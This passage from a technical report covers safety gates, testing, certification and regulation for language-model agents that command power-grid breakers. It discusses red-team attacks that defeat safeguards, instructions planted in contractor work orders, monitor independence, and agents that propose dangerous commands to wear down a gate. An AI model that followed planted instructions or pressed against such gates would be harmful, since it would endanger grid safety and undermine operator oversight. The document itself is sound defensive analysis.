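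The adviser made a large difference to GPT-5.4-mini. Claude's adviser approved many of the requests that GPT's had vetoed. With only 72 sessions in each condition, the increase from 33.3% to 43.1% could be chance, as could the small increase with all ten safeguards. But the same safeguards clearly protected the two models unequally. Lee and colleagues suggest that some safeguards act only on properly structured requests, and that Claude wrote more of its harmful decisions in ordinary prose.

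Of the 149 replayed attacks, 50 defeated at least one model and none defeated all four. Lee and colleagues describe the models' weaknesses as nearly disjoint and suggest combining different models and letting any of them veto an action. The figures support this less than they appear to, because if each model failed at random at its measured rate, about 55 attacks would defeat at least one model and almost certainly none would defeat all four. Each model also faced each attack only once, so a second run might produce a different list of failures for the same model. Repeated runs would show whether each model consistently fails on the same attacks.

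The simulator is a simplified text model of a plant, and fixed rules stand in for the human who approves important actions, so the success rates are weak evidence about a real reactor or its staff. They do show that giving several agents different job titles does not replace a gate.

### How strong the published evidence is

Dantas and colleagues give utilities a good reason not to skip stages by relying on published results. They searched six databases in May 2026 using PRISMA, a set of guidelines for systematic reviews, and selected 38 studies from 71 records. They graded the field's nine main claims with GRADE, a system from medicine that rates certainty as High, Moderate, Low or Very Low. Each claim started at High and could lose a level for each of four problems: weak study methods, conflicting results, unrealistic test conditions, and too little data.

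Seven claims were finally rated Very Low, including the verifier tax and the claim that runtime enforcement achieves 100% compliance in closed domains, which rests on the Agent-C and AgentSpec studies. The other two claims, rated Moderate, are that no agent scored above 60% on a broad safety benchmark and that language models usually write temporal logic with correct syntax. Neither of these two is about whether gates work.

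A Very Low grade means that larger studies would probably produce a substantially different number, not that the claim is false. The grades may be too high, since GRADE normally starts observational studies at Low. According to the survey, readers who prefer that rule should lower every rating by one level.

The survey also missed relevant work. One person chose the original studies. A repeat search in September returned only 13 of the original 38 studies, along with ten eligible ones that the first search should have found. Three reviewers mostly agreed on which records qualified, so the search was a bigger weakness than the selection. A more complete search could change some grades, but it would still show that most of the field's tests took place in sandboxes rather than on working plants.

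### Shadow operation and the record it needs

In shadow operation, the agent and gate receive live data and log their decisions while operators run the grid as before. The gate can also check the operators' commands. If they issue 200 a day, it will check 18,000 in three months, and a false-block rate of 0.1% would produce about 18 false blocks for engineers to examine. The miss rate is much harder to measure this way because trained operators rarely issue dangerous commands, so the utility still needs the simulated and adversarial tests to estimate it.

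Shadow results also become less informative after a disagreement. If the agent would have opened line 2 but the dispatcher opens line 3, the agent's next proposal responds to a grid state that its own choice would not have created.

Live data are still valuable for testing rules that depend on past events, such as the breaker rule with its eight-hour approval, because common agent benchmarks cannot test these rules. Kekatos and colleagues audited three sets of recordings in October 2026. They found explicit approvals in none of 6,899 AgentDojo runs, six of 483 STAC attacks and two of 571 records in R-Judge, a collection of labelled agent behaviour. None of the three sets has real timestamps, structured descriptions of the system's state, or labels showing which actions can be undone.

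The main obstacle is the design of the tests, so better extraction from the recordings would not solve this. When the researchers also searched STAC's user messages for permission, they found it in 39 attacks, but it came before the harmful step in only three. AgentDojo's users give only a single instruction. In τ-bench, where users and agents converse, 52.5% of 1,980 recordings contain permission before a change to the data. However, τ-bench has no labelled attacks, so researchers cannot use it to measure how many attacks a rule would catch. Kekatos and colleagues recommend a benchmark that combines τ-bench's conversations with AgentDojo's attack labels.

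They also propose keeping a twelve-field record of every event. The table shows an example record for a command to open line 2 in the three-line grid when the town needs 70 MW.

| Field | Example | What it allows the gate or an auditor to check |
|---|---|---|
| `timestamp` | 12 January, 14:02:07 | Whether an approval has expired, or a breaker has operated too often |
| `actor` | Switching agent, version 3 | Whether the agent has approved its own request |
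| `tool` | Grid control interface | Whether the agent may use this interface |
| `action` | Open branch | Which rules apply |
| `object` | Line 2 | Whether the approval covers this line |
| `recipient` | Controller at substation A | Whether the command went to the right device |
| `source` | Work order 4471 | Where the request came from |
| `approval_id` | Permit 882 | Whether the permit system issued this approval |
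| `session_id` | Afternoon shift, task 16 | Which earlier events belong to this task |
| `state_before` | Three lines in service, 23.3 MW each | Whether the command suited the conditions |
| `state_after` | Line 2 open, 35 MW on each of the others | Whether the prediction was right |
| `trust_domain` | Work order from an outside contractor: untrusted | Whether the gate may rely on the order's text |

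In shadow operation, the agent's command never runs, so `state_after` can hold only a prediction, and the log must mark it as one. The twelve fields describe the action but not the gate's decision. A utility should also log the verdict, the reason for it, and the versions of the rules and network model. Without these, it can't reconstruct why the gate released a command six months earlier.

### Limited authority, then wider authority

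ADMITBench defines three levels of authority that could serve as steps. At A0 the agent may explain, recommend checks and suggest escalation. At A1 it may propose limited corrective actions for a person to approve. At A2 it may take actions from a fixed list without approval for each one, but only within a fixed operating range. Authority can shrink during an incident, for instance when measurements become unreliable, but the agent cannot expand it by arguing that the situation requires more.

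The first real commands should be small, easy to reverse and well away from any limit. A utility could begin with generator changes of up to 5 MW, on weekdays, with a dispatcher watching. ENEOS was similarly cautious when it introduced its controller.

This stage is the first proper test of the dispatchers. In shadow operation, they can ignore the agent without consequence, so the logs cannot show whether they will approve its proposals too readily once approved actions are carried out. To test this, the utility can measure how long dispatchers spend on each approval and occasionally include a proposal they should reject, with the gate set to block it even if they approve it.

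It should then widen one limit at a time. If it raises the cap to 20 MW, adds night shifts and introduces a second agent in the same month, it will struggle to tell which change caused a problem. It should also test agents together, even if each has a clean record, because each could relieve its own overloaded line by sending power onto the other's.

No benchmark result is enough to authorise any of these steps. Misra and colleagues say a site still needs its own engineering review, operator training, approval by an accountable person, and *management of change*, the formal process for reviewing modifications to a plant. The test results can then be used as evidence in the safety case.

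### Watching for drift and near misses

Once the agent is in service, the utility can compare the predicted and measured states after every released command. Suppose the twin predicts 35 MW on each remaining line and the meters read 38 MW. The command was safe, but a 3 MW error after every operation suggests a mistake in the network model. Engineers can correct the model before a command comes close enough to a limit for the error to matter.

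Other kinds of drift appear in the gate's log. A rise in refusals may mean that the agent has changed, the grid is under more strain or someone is attacking it. A fall may matter just as much, because a rule may have stopped working. To check the rules, a utility could borrow Toyoda and colleagues' start-up check and send a forbidden command every day to a test breaker that controls nothing.

A *near miss* is an event that could easily have caused harm but did not. The utility should investigate at least these:

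- a released command that left a line closer to its limit than predicted;
- an unsafe command that one safeguard missed and another stopped;
- a refusal that an operator overrode, where the gate turned out to be right;
- a fallback that worked with little time to spare;
- a breaker movement with no matching release or operator's order.

Near misses are much more common than accidents, so they provide earlier warning. A falling count may only mean that staff are reporting fewer of them, so the utility should collect as many as possible automatically from the twelve-field record. It should also set in advance the number or severity of near misses at which the agent loses some of its authority.

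### What to retest after a change

Changing the model does not invalidate the proof behind Rafy's gate, but it can change nearly everything else, including how often the gate refuses actions, what the agent tries next and how many cases reach an operator. NRT-Bench shows that how much a safeguard helps can also depend on the model.

| Change | What to test again | Where to restart |
|---|---|---|
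| The agent's model, instructions or tools | Response to refusals, resistance to attacks, speed, number of escalations | Simulation and adversarial tests, then shadow operation |
| The judge's model or instructions | Miss rate, false-block rate and threshold | Labelled examples and new attacks, then shadow operation |
| A rule | Proofs, scenarios, and the rule's verdicts on recorded commands | Simulation, then shadow operation |
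| Equipment, ratings or records | Network model, safe states and fallback | Simulation and fault injection, plus hardware tests for a new controller |
| The gate's software or computer | Coverage, delay, and whether it fails closed | Fault injection and hardware in the loop |
| Staffing or procedures | Time to take over, and quality of approvals | Exercises with operators, under limited authority |

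The utility should make these changes separately where it can, as in Stormbreaker's configuration transfer. It also needs a contract that prohibits the vendor from replacing a hosted model without notice, because otherwise a new version would go into use untested under the old name.

An urgent security patch may not leave time for three months of shadow operation. In that case, the utility can limit the agent to giving advice, install the patch, rerun the automated tests and restore the agent's authority step by step. For planned changes, it can run the new version in shadow beside the old one and compare their decisions on the same live data. Engineers need to examine only the cases where the two differ, plus a sample where they agree, in case both are wrong.

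## Technical standards and certification

A utility that has tested an agent and its gate still has to convince people outside the project, such as a safety assessor, an insurer or a regulator. They usually judge a system against a published technical standard. *Certification* means that an independent body has examined the system and found that it meets such a standard.

Certifying a language model for a safety role is very difficult. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by the aviation standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE, explains why, for learned models in general. Conventional certification relies on engineers writing a design that others can read and tracing the source code to requirements. A learned model gets its behaviour from data, so nobody can trace its inner workings to requirements in the same way.

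Developers usually leave the AI component uncertified and surround it with simpler parts that an assessor can certify. A monitor checks the actions the component requests, and a fallback takes over when the monitor rejects one, as in the Simplex architecture. According to Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020), the learned component may still behave unexpectedly, but the surrounding architecture keeps this from affecting safety. If an assessor accepts this argument, the developer receives *certification credit* for the monitor and can supply less evidence about the AI component.

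### Earning credit for a monitor

The assessor first needs evidence that the agent cannot interfere with the gate. Running the gate on a separate computer with separate credentials provides most of that evidence. But even an agent that cannot reach the gate can weaken its protection by proposing dangerous commands more often. Suppose an agent proposes one command a year that would cause an overload, and the gate wrongly releases one in 1,000 such commands. The utility can expect an overload about once in 1,000 years. If a new model proposes 100 such commands a year, the utility can expect an overload about once in ten years with the same gate.

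A utility can prevent this by setting the gate to suspend the agent after, say, five refused overloads in a year, until an engineer investigates. The worst case is then about one overload in 200 years, whichever model the agent uses.

A *common-cause failure* is a single event or mistake that disables two safeguards meant to back each other up. Suppose a gate and an independent overload controller each fail on one dangerous command in 100. If their failures are independent, both fail on one command in 10,000. Engineers often allow for shared causes with a *beta factor*, β, the share of each safeguard's failures that also disable the other. With β = 5%, the chance that both fail is

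0.05 × 0.01 + (0.95 × 0.01)² ≈ 0.0006,

or about one in 1,700. Nearly all of that comes from the shared causes, so making β smaller helps more than improving either safeguard's own hardware.

On the grid, a faulty update might reach both the gate and the backup at once. If both read line ratings from the same register, a wrong rating is worse, because it will defeat both safeguards on every command that affects that line.

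ISO/IEC TR 5469, reissued in India as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), recommends combining redundancy with diversity. For AI components, this can mean separate teams, training data, hardware and sensors. If the monitor uses AI, its developers have to consider how independent it is from the system it monitors, and it would be hard to argue that a monitor running on the same language model as the agent is independent.

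A median delay like the one Rafy reports is not enough, because the slowest response is the one that matters. An assessor would need an upper limit on the delay when the computer is busy and the network is congested, plus the time the fallback takes to act.

Credit also applies only to hazards that the monitor can detect. Rafy's gate could earn credit for line overloads but not for voltage collapse, which its model leaves out. A designer could add strict limits for every other hazard, but TR 5469 warns that simple limits can restrict a learned component so much that it behaves like the limiter, leaving no reason to have it.

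### Where the standards stand

No committee wrote the standards below specifically for language-model agents, though several leave room for an agent that stays outside the safety function.

| Standard | Status in early December 2026 | Room for a language-model agent |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508, functional safety | 2010 edition current, third edition in development | Behind a conventional gate |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469, AI and functional safety | Published in 2024 as guidance | Behind a conventional gate |
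| ISO/IEC TS 22440, AI and functional safety | In development | Intended for AI of all types, with detail on machine learning |
| ASTM F3269-21, run-time assurance | Published and active | As the "unassured function" on an aircraft |
| SAE ARP6983 / EUROCAE ED-324, machine learning in aviation | Draft | None in the first issue |
| EASA specifications on AI trustworthiness | Proposed | Not yet addressed specifically |
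| ISO 21448, safety of the intended functionality | Published in 2022 | Not addressed specifically; written for road vehicles |
| ISO/PAS 8800, AI in road vehicles | Published in 2024 | Not addressed specifically; written for road vehicles |
| UL 4600, autonomous products | Published, third edition 2023 | Possible in principle, through a safety case |
| IEC 62443, industrial security | Published as a series | As software with restricted access |

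### Functional safety

*Functional safety* is the part of safety that depends on protective systems working correctly. IEC 61508 is the general functional safety standard for electrical and electronic systems, and it defines the safety integrity levels. TR 5469 summarises the order of preference for risk reduction in the IEC 61508 series: inherently safe design, then guards and protective devices, then information for users. A gate is a protective device, which ranks second, so an assessor could ask why the agent needs to command breakers at all if advice would be enough.

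TR 5469 classifies AI by its use and its technology. Of the technology classes, Class I covers AI that existing safety standards can handle, Class II covers AI that needs additional methods, and Class III covers AI for which the report identifies no adequate methods. According to the report, deep-learning models are likely to fall into Class II or III. A general-purpose language model probably belongs in Class III.

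The usage levels run from A, where the AI is part of the safety-related system, to D, where it is not part of the safety function and cannot affect it. At Level D, existing standards apply to every class of AI, and the AI may keep learning in service. At every other level, there is no known set of requirements for Class III AI.

The grid agent is not part of the safety function, so it falls under Level C or Level D. The report's example of Level C is an AI technique that changes how often a safety system has to act, and the grid agent does this whenever it proposes a dangerous command. To claim Level D, a utility must show "sufficient segregation and behaviour control". A limit on refused commands would strengthen that claim, though an assessor might still disagree.

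A language-model judge inside the gate is harder to classify because it takes part in the safety decision. A utility can still use one to block extra commands, but it should not claim a measured risk reduction from the judge under this scheme.

TR 5469 sets no requirements. The ISO/IEC TS 22440 series is meant to supply them, and its scope includes using conventional safety functions to make an AI system safe, which is the grid gate's approach. *Artificial intelligence*, a page from the German standards body DIN, lists Part 1, the requirements, as a project. Part 2 will give guidance, and *New Work Item Proposal*, from the British standards body BSI, describes it as applying to all types of AI unless it specifies otherwise. Part 3 of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* will contain examples, and comments on a committee draft closed in April 2026.

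The third edition of IEC 61508 will refer to this work. Voting on Part 1 closed on 13 November 2026, and the changes IEC lists include clarifying AI's place in the scope. A draft scope in BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* applies the standard to Class I software, and to Class II software in combination with TS 22440. It applies safety integrity levels to the hardware that runs Class III software, but does not apply the standard to the software itself. BSI's draft scope for Part 3 mentions Class III in a clause that is hard to interpret, so the published text may differ.

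The new edition will be stricter for conventional gates. According to IEC, Part 2 introduces requirements on common-cause failures and diagnostic functions. The draft scope of Part 1 confirms that a gate cannot receive a final SIL by itself, even if a vendor sells it as suitable for SIL 2.

The draft allows a person to be part of a safety-related system but does not cover human factors in detail. A utility that relies on a dispatcher as its fallback will therefore need other evidence that the dispatcher can respond in time.

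### Aviation

Aviation has the standard closest to the gate design. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), known as F3269-21, offers *run-time assurance* as an alternative to assuring a complex function when it is designed. The complex function can be a learned model, or commercial software whose source code is unavailable. Four parts surround it:

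- an *input manager*, which handles the data that the other parts need,
- a *safety monitor*, which detects when the aircraft is approaching a boundary,
- a *switch*, which transfers control, and
- a *recovery function*, which keeps the aircraft safe.

Developers use the standard to derive requirements for these parts, write them into the specification of the larger system, and then verify and validate them. The parts must also meet the *design assurance level* that a safety assessment assigns. These levels run from A, for functions whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, for those whose failure has no safety effect. The appendices include examples covering a ground-collision avoidance system, a machine-learning autopilot, and timing requirements.

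The committee wrote the standard for uncrewed aircraft, although parts of it may suit crewed aircraft and ground systems. It does not cover the integration of hardware and software, where a shared computer could disable both the monitor and the recovery function. ASTM presents the practice as an expected route to acceptance for functions that have been hard to certify, but following it does not by itself certify an aircraft or a power grid.

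ARP6983/ED-324 is intended to assure the learned component itself. As of August 2025, the draft covered only models that are trained by supervised learning, in which people supply the correct answers, and that stop learning before they enter service. Developers could not use it for functions above design assurance level C. It did not cover security or human factors.

The first issue of ED-324 leaves out current language-model agents, whose training usually includes reinforcement learning. A second issue is supposed to cover more techniques, but the first is already late. The committee received about 1,800 comments in its first SAE ballot and was aiming to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's WG-114 now lists ED-324 as a draft due on 31 December 2026, and a study of what reinforcement learning would require as due in mid-2027.

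The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is preparing rules for the whole field. EASA (2026) told a September conference of Asian and Pacific regulators that the amount of evidence should match the risk and how much people rely on the AI. An AI tool used by an aviation organisation may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output, but it does if a safety-related activity relies on unverified output. The same reasoning supports using a gate to verify an agent's actions. EASA adds that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough, because the person needs a workable role, training and a means of recovery.

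In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that a second proposal was due in 2026 to apply them to particular areas of aviation. Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026) reports that the agency was still working towards such requirements in September.

EASA (2026) also published a draft of its latest guidance in June and took comments until August. The draft adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and "advanced automation", where the human may be remote or absent. EASA does not mention language models in either of its summaries of these documents, but it listed them among the emerging technologies for discussion at its September event.

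### Road vehicles and autonomous products

Most functional-safety work concerns equipment or software failures. ISO 21448 covers harm that occurs without such a failure, because a function's design or performance is inadequate for the situation. For example, an undamaged camera may misread an unusual road scene. The standard applies to road vehicles, but this kind of hazard is common with grid agents. In the tampered work order example, the line overloads even though the agent, the network connection and the breaker all work as designed.

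ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO, 2024), deals more directly with AI in vehicles. It is a *publicly available specification*, which ISO can issue faster than a full international standard. In February 2026, ISO (2026) listed proposals for two new parts, one on definitions and concepts and one on general requirements.

UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products, requires developers to make a structured argument, supported by evidence, that their product is safe. It does not prescribe a design, so a developer could use a monitor and fallback but would have to justify them for each hazard. Of the vehicle and product standards, it is the most useful model for a grid operator.

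### Industrial security

IEC 61508 leaves most protection against deliberate attack to other standards. BSI's draft requires developers to consider malevolent actions in the hazard analysis and refers them to IEC 62443 for security requirements. A utility whose agent reads contractors' documents should treat instructions planted in those documents as a foreseeable attack.

IEC 62443 divides an industrial network into *zones*, groups of equipment with similar security needs, and *conduits*, the controlled connections between them. A utility could put the agent in one zone and the breakers in another, with the gate on the only conduit that carries commands between them. An assessor can then check the accounts, firewall rules and remote connections for routes that bypass the gate.

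The series also defines four *security levels* by the threat they should withstand, from accidental misuse at level 1 to a skilled, well-resourced attacker at level 4. These are easy to confuse with SILs, but they do not measure how often a safety function fails.

### A safety case for the grid agent

With so many partial standards, a utility needs a way to connect the evidence, and a *safety case* can provide one. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It breaks one main claim into smaller claims that engineers can test. A good safety case also names *defeaters*, observations that would show a claim to be false.

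Suppose a utility lets its agent open lines and change generator output on one named network. The agent has no other access to equipment, and the gate checks each command with a digital twin. The 100-year target below is only an example, since the utility would have to justify its own.

| | Claim | Main evidence | Observation that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top claim | The agent's commands overload a line at most once in 100 years on average | The five subclaims together | An overload in the first year that investigators trace to a released command |
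| Mediation | Every command from the agent reaches the equipment only through the gate | List of credentials, network tests, comparison of gate and substation logs | A breaker moves without a matching release, protective trip or operator's order |
| Rules | The gate's rules forbid every command that the twin predicts will overload a line, and match the switching procedures | Proof of the overload rule, review by dispatchers, mutation tests | A dispatcher finds a permitted sequence that the procedures forbid |
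| Evidence | The measurements, ratings and network model are accurate to within the gate's 2 MW margin | Audit of ratings, independent readings, comparison of predicted and measured flows | A flow after switching differs from the prediction by more than 2 MW |
| Fallback | After a refusal or a gate failure, a backup or operator acts before a line overheats | Fault injection, timed drills | In a drill, taking over takes longer than the time available |
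| Residual risk | Other safeguards cover the remaining hazards, or a named manager has accepted them | Hazard list, relay studies, signed acceptance | A near miss involves a hazard that is not on the list |

If the claimed average of one overload in 100 years were true, there would be only about a 1% chance of an overload in the first year. An overload that early would not strictly disprove the claim, but the utility should withdraw the agent's authority while it investigates.

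Most of the other defeaters can appear before anything goes wrong. For example, a 3 MW gap between predicted and measured flow defeats the evidence claim even if the line stays within its rating. With a 2 MW margin, the gate would release a command predicted to bring the flow on a line rated at 40 MW to 38 MW, and a 3 MW error would bring the actual flow to 41 MW.

The evidence claim is also the hardest to support. In the tests on the 123-bus feeder, a gate with independent meters and a trial step still approved 12% of unsafe requests when the phase records were wrong. If an overload gate did no better with bad records, then even with every other subclaim perfect, the top claim would hold only when the agent made no more than one dangerous proposal in such conditions every 12 years. A utility that treats the agent as potentially hostile cannot assume it will make so few. The utility has to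 find and correct the bad records, or keep the agent away from the equipment they describe.

A safety case can also create false confidence. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the relevant dangers, and that a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway had undermined the work. Writing down the defeaters in advance helps guard against this, especially if someone who did not write the case looks for them.

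### Certificates for AI agents

Companies that buy agents want assurance sooner than a safety case can provide it, and a market in agent certificates has begun to meet that demand. The scheme with the most visible backing is AIUC-1. arc42's *AIUC-1* describes it as an attempt at a standard, run commercially by one small company. The scheme's six principles include data and privacy, security, and safety.

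The certification AIUC-1 is marketed as a "SOC 2 for AI agents", according to *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. SOC 2 is a widely used audit of how service companies protect customer data. AIUC-1 covers risks that existing certifications leave out, such as prompt injection and unauthorised actions by agents. Outside firms carry out the audits, including Sensiba, which describes itself in *AIUC-1 Certification Services* as provisionally accredited for the work.

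In June 2026, the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a non-profit security organisation, announced that companies in its public registry could add an AIUC-1 trustmark to their listings if they already held the certificate. The trustmark makes certificates easier to find but adds no new evidence about the companies' agents.

According to the Cloud Security Alliance, AIUC-1 assesses specific agent deployments, including their controls and oversight, rather than a language model in isolation. This is an important strength, but the certified deployment may be a customer-service agent with a refund tool, and the same vendor's agent could behave very differently with access to circuit breakers.

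The certificate can support parts of the safety case. An audit of access controls could support the vendor's part of the mediation claim, and adversarial tests could give some idea of how often the agent will propose dangerous actions. The certificate cannot establish that the utility's line ratings are right, that its dispatchers can take over in time or that the gate's overload rule is correct. A utility should ask for the full audit report, including the model version, tools, attacks and failures, and use the findings that apply to its own plant.

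*What to Make of AIUC-1* argues that new certifications begin as claims and gain credibility through repeated scrutiny. For critical systems, the most useful scrutiny would compare the number of incidents involving certified and uncertified agents in service. Until someone does that, an AIUC-1 certificate is better evidence of a vendor's security practices than of physical safety.

Common Criteria is an established international scheme for evaluating the security of products against stated requirements. ISO's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (26160) would add guidance and requirements for products with AI functions. The standard is still a working group draft, and evaluations under it would not test whether a command is safe for the grid.

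### Objections to certifying agents

Vendors replace models far faster than certification bodies can assess them. F3269-21 addresses this problem well for the agent itself. Because the safety argument rests on the monitor and recovery function, developers can upgrade the unassured function after the first certification with minimal changes to the approval. This approach works for the grid only if the safety case assumes nothing about how the old model behaved.

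It does not work for a learned judge inside the gate, because replacing the judge changes the safety function. TR 5469 also warns that continuous learning undermines verification, because the function drifts from the behaviour engineers tested. *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* (2026) proposes continuous safety assurance across a system's life cycle, which is sensible, but someone still has to decide which changes must wait for new approval.

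Assessors can evaluate a gate that permits only four commands by examining the effects of those commands, however the agent arrives at them. This answers the objection that nobody can specify everything a general-purpose agent might do. The argument fails if the agent also has a shell that can reach the control network, because its actions are then no longer limited to the four commands. Even those commands can be misused within all the limits, for example to disconnect one customer's supply, so the safety case has to address misuse separately.

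Assessors may also lack the skills to judge these systems, because relay engineers and AI specialists may not know enough about each other's fields to recognise risks such as prompt injection or an unsafe switching sequence. In response, a joint group of AI and functional-safety experts is writing TS 22440, and the third edition of IEC 61508 adds requirements for people's competence and the independence of safety assurance. EASA advises aviation authorities to set up groups that combine safety, operations, data, cybersecurity, legal and human-factors expertise.

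Keeping the language model outside the safety function reduces the problem further, because most of the assessment then concerns power-flow software, access control and breakers, which existing specialists understand. They will still need an AI security tester to attack the boundary between the agent and the gate. The utility should choose that tester, because a vendor paying for its own certificate has little reason to hire the most persistent one.

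## Laws and official guidance for infrastructure operators

A utility may have no legal duty to obtain any of these certificates, because few binding rules mention AI agents on critical systems. The European Union has passed a law, but its relevant duties start only in December 2027. US agencies have published detailed but non-binding advice. For now, older rules about control rooms and reactors often constrain agents the most.

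### When an agent falls under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, places its heaviest duties on *high-risk* systems. In the 2024 text, Annex III classes infrastructure AI as high-risk if it is meant to serve as a safety component in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

Under Article 3, a component counts as a safety component if it performs a safety function or if its failure endangers people or property. An agent that opens power lines seems to meet the second test. But one of the Act's recitals, which guide courts but aren't binding, describes safety components of infrastructure more narrowly, as systems that directly protect the infrastructure or people but that the infrastructure can function without, such as a water pressure monitor. An agent that switches lines for maintenance doesn't directly protect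 either, so its owner could argue that the Act's high-risk duties don't apply, though a cautious utility would assume that they do.

Rafy's power-flow check applies only rules that people wrote, so it probably isn't an AI system under the Act. A language-model judge, however, is an AI system, and it performs a safety function when used inside a gate. Adding one could therefore make a utility's gate a high-risk system even if the agent is not. The recital excludes components used solely for cybersecurity, which might cover a judge that only checks for planted instructions. The utility has a legal as well as a technical reason to prefer an exact rule to a judge where such a rule exists.

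Most duties fall on the *provider*, who develops a system or puts it on the market, and fewer on the *deployer*, who uses it. Under Article 25, a deployer becomes the provider if it changes a system's purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk. A utility that buys a general office agent and connects it to circuit breakers could therefore take on the provider's duties. If the vendor has clearly ruled out high-risk use, it does not have to give the utility its documentation.

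### The new dates and the missing standards

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation took effect six days earlier, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports. The new date for Annex III systems is 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. High-risk AI embedded in regulated products has until 2 August 2028. *Digital Omnibus Package on Artificial Intelligence adopted*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, describes the changes as mainly about deadlines and supervisory powers, with the risk-based approach intact.

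One reason for the delay was that companies lacked the standards they needed. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that legislators wanted standards, common specifications and guidelines to be available before the high-risk duties began. Once the EU has cited a *harmonised standard* in its Official Journal, a provider that follows it is presumed to meet the duties it covers. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing these standards, and the first draft, on quality management, reached public enquiry in October 2025. Without such a standard, a utility has to work out for itself what level of robustness is "appropriate" for an agent that switches power lines.

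The 2024 Act exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. An agent that enters service in early 2027 could therefore remain exempt for years. Replacing its underlying model might end the exemption, which is another reason to record every replacement.

### Whether a gate would satisfy the Act

The Act sets goals and leaves the design to the provider. The table compares four of its duties with what a gate can contribute.

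| Duty | What the Act requires | What a gate contributes | What the utility still needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | Identify foreseeable risks and misuse, and reduce them, by design where possible | Prevention of the hazards its rules cover | Measures for other hazards, such as voltage collapse in Rafy's design |
| Logging (Articles 12, 19 and 26) | Automatic records of events, kept for at least six months | A record of every command and verdict | A record of what the agent had read |
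| Human oversight (Article 14) | People who can understand the system, override it, guard against automation bias, and stop it in a safe state | Refused commands passed to an operator with reasons | Operators with enough training and time to act |
| Robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15) | Resilience to errors, faults and attacks, for which backup plans are one option | A barrier against planted commands that break a rule | Trustworthy measurements, a tested fallback, and protection for the gate itself |

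A gate would therefore be good evidence of compliance, but it would not be enough by itself. The Act does not require a check before each action or human approval of each one. Stopping an agent partway through a switching sequence may leave the grid in an unsafe state, which makes the safe-state requirement in Article 14 harder to meet.

For infrastructure, the provider assesses its own compliance, with no outside examination required. The incentive to do this honestly comes from enforcement, since breaches of the high-risk duties can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the amendment also expands the enforcement role of the EU's AI Office. A provider whose high-risk system causes a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure will have to report it within two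 days.

Some other EU laws apply sooner. Under the NIS2 Directive on cybersecurity, larger energy companies must already manage the risks to their networks and give early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours. The Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, requires outside assessment of safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning. That description may not cover a frozen model. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* treats machinery as a special case under the amended AI Act, so a plant owner has to read the Act and the Machinery Regulation together.

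### What US agencies advise operators

The official guidance most relevant to the grid agent is on AI in operational technology, which CISA and its partner agencies issued in December 2025 for owners and operators of critical infrastructure. It is voluntary, but after an accident an investigator or insurer may well ask why a utility departed from it.

The agencies write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these environments, because the models may be too unreliable for critical decisions and can invent plausible but false information. Rafy's arrangement fits this advice, because conventional software decides whether a command is safe. A gate that relied on a language model to release commands would conflict with the advice, but using a model only to refuse commands that other checks have allowed is easier to defend.

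CISA and its partners also advise operators to limit active AI control without a human in the loop, because of safety concerns and delays. They warn that when AI directly influences control, problems can escalate before operators notice. The word "limit" allows some automatic action, and the agencies suggest using safety thresholds and readings from other sensors to determine when a person steps in. A gate can apply those thresholds but cannot replace the person, so a utility that lets its agent open lines without approval should record why it considers the exception safe.

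Other recommendations are easier to turn into a design:

- **Fallback.** Every AI-enabled process should be able to revert to conventional automation or manual control, and operators should set the performance level at which it does so.
- **Logs.** Operators should record the AI's inputs and outputs under an identity distinct from those of ordinary users and machines.
- **Vendors.** Contracts should let the operator disable AI features, and vendors should disclose signs that their AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action.
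- **Network access.** Systems should push data out of the control network, without giving the AI a standing connection into it.

An agent that commands breakers needs some inbound path, so it can't fully meet the last recommendation. Storing the credentials in the gate rather than in the agent comes close.

In spring 2026, six agencies published guidance on agents of all kinds. It covers critical infrastructure, and NSA (2026) encouraged organisations to adopt it. Australia's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC), the lead author, advises organisations to consider lower-risk alternatives to an agent, including abolishing a low-value process. For a utility, this might mean removing a redundant form instead of building an agent to fill it in.

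NIST, the US standards institute, is working on more detailed tools. In August 2025 it proposed security controls, adapted from its general catalogue, for single agents and groups of agents. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continues a series on how agents should identify themselves and obtain permission to act. In November, NIST (2026) released a draft classification of attacks on agents and ways to mitigate them, open for comment until 18 December. These documents can help an engineer protect the route to the gate, but they create no duties for a utility.

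### The October 2026 incident practices

The press described NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (October 2026) both as guidance for test environments and as a script for handling rogue agents. The document covers both subjects. "Super intelligence", or SI, is the US government's current term for AI, and here it does not imply abilities beyond those of today's systems.

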